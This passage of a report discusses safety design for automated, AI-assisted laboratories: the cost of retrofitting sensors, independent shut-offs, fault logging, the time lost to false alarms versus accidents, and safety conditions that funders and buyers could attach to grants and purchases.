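| User identity | Replacing shared accounts; nobody can tell who ordered past runs | Settle early |
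| Log format | Converting old records, which may lack the necessary details | Settle early, with room for new fields |
| Rule lists | Editing and testing a file | Revise often |
| Thresholds | Changing and testing a number | Revise as measurements come in |
| Screening models | Replacing software and repeating its tests | Replace when a better one is available |

Pipetting robots with built-in pressure monitoring cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000, according to Setty and colleagues, who instead added a webcam and a vision model to a much cheaper robot. They estimate that the vision model costs $1.63 per plate in the default setting and $10.33 if it examines every well. At the higher price, checking about 10,000 plates would cost $100,000. The retrofit is good value for a small laboratory that works with colored liquids, but it misses most faults with water. Rules are easier to add later than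 sensors, since the same team can add rules for a new type of experiment by editing one file.

An independent shut-off also makes later changes to the AI safer. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a warning system for ships that refuel with hydrogen. AI models predict how a leak will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate, conventional shutdown system closes the valves at a set gas concentration, whatever the AI predicts, so engineers can update the AI without changing the shutdown system. The team has tested the predictions only on recorded data from a test channel, but a laboratory could copy the separation. If its shut-off depended on the AI, the laboratory would have to run new safety tests after every model update.

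The format of a laboratory's fault logs affects how hard it is to add safety checks later. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory run by an AI agent, where the system calls for a person when the same fault occurs twice in a row. The software recognizes a repeat by the type of error and the device or setting involved. It ignores the text of the error message, which contains volumes and times that change with every run. It also saves the count, so restarting the server can't erase it. This check would be much harder to add in a laboratory that had recorded each fault only as a sentence.

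Builders can leave room to add some safety features later by buying a dispenser with a cut-off socket, choosing ducts with spare capacity and leaving blank fields in the log. Suppose a socket adds $500 to the price of a machine, and replacing a machine without one would cost $20,000. The socket is worth buying if the chance that the laboratory will need it is more than 2.5%.

Features that are easy to change are also easy to get wrong, as when a researcher in Toronto raised the injection limit outside the approval process. A laboratory should therefore start with a procedure for approving, testing and reversing changes, even though the rules themselves will change. *La Agente Óptima* rules out fully remote setup by requiring a technician to complete it at the robot's own computer before a campaign can start.

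### What the checks cost in time

Automatic checks also slow the laboratory down every day. The daily cost is

steps × (time per check + share of steps wrongly stopped × time to clear each stop)

In a laboratory that runs 1,000 one-minute steps a day, a two-second check before each step would add about 33 minutes. If the checks also wrongly stopped 6.2% of the steps, staff would have 62 false alarms to clear. At ten minutes each, that would take 10 hours and 20 minutes, almost 19 times as long as the checks themselves. If the machines waited each time, a day's work would take more than 27 hours.

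The 6.2% is only an illustration. *LabGuard* measured this false-intervention rate on safe cases in simulation, not on individual steps in a working laboratory. In ordinary simulated tasks, its software intervened in less than 0.5% of control steps, but each control step lasts only about a twentieth of a second. Neither figure gives the true rate for one-minute steps, so a laboratory would have to measure its own.

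The ten-minute figure is also an assumption. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, studied people who used a robot arm to fix laboratory faults remotely. In one test, eight people steered the arm around obstacles until its camera lined up with a marker. Successful attempts took 77 seconds on average at first and about 40 seconds after practice and a demonstration. Fewer than half of the participants' first two attempts succeeded, but all eight succeeded on the sixth.

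The hands-on part of clearing a fault can therefore take about a minute, but somebody still has to notice the alarm, work out what happened and decide whether it is safe to continue. If the alarm wakes a student at 3 a.m., the whole process will probably take more than ten minutes. Remote repair also requires an arm that can reach the fault and a camera with a view of it, which is another reason to settle the layout early.

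| Share of steps wrongly stopped | Time to clear each | Daily time for checks | Daily time for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | 10 minutes | 33 minutes | 10 hours 20 minutes |
| 6.2% | 1 minute | 33 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 0.5% | 10 minutes | 33 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 0.5% | 1 minute | 33 minutes | 5 minutes |

If each false alarm stops work for ten minutes, false alarms take more time than the checks once they affect more than one step in 300. A laboratory that wants to save time should therefore usually reduce false alarms before speeding up the checks. People who have to clear 62 false alarms a day will also be tempted to switch the checks off.

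Making the checks less sensitive would reduce false alarms but might also catch fewer dangerous actions. Translating the rules better can reduce false alarms and catch more dangerous actions, as it did for *LabGuard*. In the example, *LabGuard*'s drop in false interventions from 11.3% to 6.2% would save staff eight and a half hours a day.

Slow safety checks are best done once, before the run starts. One language model that Setty and colleagues tested took about six seconds to review a robot's program, and a free model took about 57 seconds. A 57-second check adds little to a run of several hours, but repeating it before each of 1,000 steps would add almost 16 hours.

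The response to an alarm should also depend on the danger. Flehmig and colleagues call an emergency shutdown costly and disruptive, so they want an early warning that lets operators take a milder step first. A laboratory could slow a pump when a temperature starts to look abnormal, and cut the power only when it nears the limit. But if a process moves too fast for a warning, the laboratory has to accept some unnecessary shutdowns.

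### What accidents and bad data cost

Accidents also take time. Suppose a laboratory runs one-minute steps around the clock, and a serious fire would close it for 90 days. Adding a two-second check to each step, with no false alarms, would reduce its output by about 3%, or 12 days' work a year. The checks would save time overall if they prevented one such fire every seven and a half years.

If the checks also wrongly stopped 0.5% of steps for ten minutes each, the time lost would rise to 28 days a year, and they would have to prevent a fire about every three years to make up for it. If they wrongly stopped 6.2% of steps, the laboratory would lose 144 days a year, and no laboratory has enough fires for the time saved alone to justify that.

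This comparison leaves out injuries, which are the main reason to have the checks. If a gas alarm loses more working days than it saves, a laboratory that handles chlorine should find out why the alarm keeps going off rather than remove it. A laboratory that mixes food coloring has no such hazard, so it can reasonably ask whether each check saves more time than it takes.

Bad data may cost laboratories money more often than accidents do, and can skew the planning software's choices for many experiments. If a pipette stops drawing up liquid on the first of 40 plates, a check that catches the fault immediately saves the other 39. Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, warns that errors in overnight cell-culture runs could ruin an experiment and put a laboratory months behind schedule. The company has a commercial interest in this warning, but replacing cells that take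 weeks to grow would delay an experiment by weeks.

Many of the best early protections, such as ventilation ducts and rupture disks, add no time to each step because they work without inspecting commands or alerting anyone. This is a stronger argument for deciding on physical protections early than any general figure for how much more late changes cost.

### Conditions on grants and purchases

A research group under pressure to publish may put off the ventilation and buy another robot. Whoever pays for the laboratory can prevent this by attaching conditions to the money. A funder could release a grant in stages:

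1. **With the proposal**, applicants submit a first hazard analysis and a plan for the features that are hard to retrofit.
2. **Before they order equipment**, someone outside the group reviews the layout, the ventilation and the shut-off.
3. **Before hazardous work starts**, the group demonstrates the protections with water in the vessels.
4. **Each year after that**, the grant pays for updating the rules and testing them with planted faults.

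The Department of Energy's call for robotics testbeds listed safety as something a proposal "may address". The department could have changed "may" to "must" and added safety to the judging criteria with very little effort.

Universities and companies can do the same when they buy equipment. A purchase contract could require a cut-off input that works without the seller's software, a separate account for each user, and logs in a documented format that the buyer can export. It could also let the buyer tighten limits without paying for a new version. A group of universities with a shared list of requirements might get a large manufacturer to redesign a robot, which one small laboratory can't do.

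Like any safety rule for a young technology, the conditions should require results, such as a heater that turns off when its coolant stops, rather than a particular brand of sensor. Low-hazard projects should need much less paperwork. Existing laboratories could meet the conditions at their next major upgrade, when they have to move machines anyway, but they should correct serious dangers sooner.

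Grants also have to pay for the engineering controls they require, because small laboratories may struggle to install them. Canty and colleagues suggest that a small group could build a single instrument to a central facility's guidelines, so that the facility could install it temporarily. If funders published such guidelines with safety features included, small groups wouldn't have to design their own, and they could do their most hazardous work at the central facility.

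There is some evidence that such requirements change designs. Australian law requires building designers to consider workers' safety, while American law doesn't. The Australian projects that Lingard and colleagues studied averaged 3.69 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.48 for the American ones. The law may not fully explain the gap, since the two industries differ in other ways.

A requirement to "consider" safety may also change very little. Lingard and colleagues cite research showing that many design changes on building sites are modest, such as anchor points for harnesses, which leave people working at the same height. A laboratory could likewise meet a vague condition by adding a warning to the approval screen. Funders should therefore ask applicants to name a hazard that their design removes, or explain why it can't remove any.
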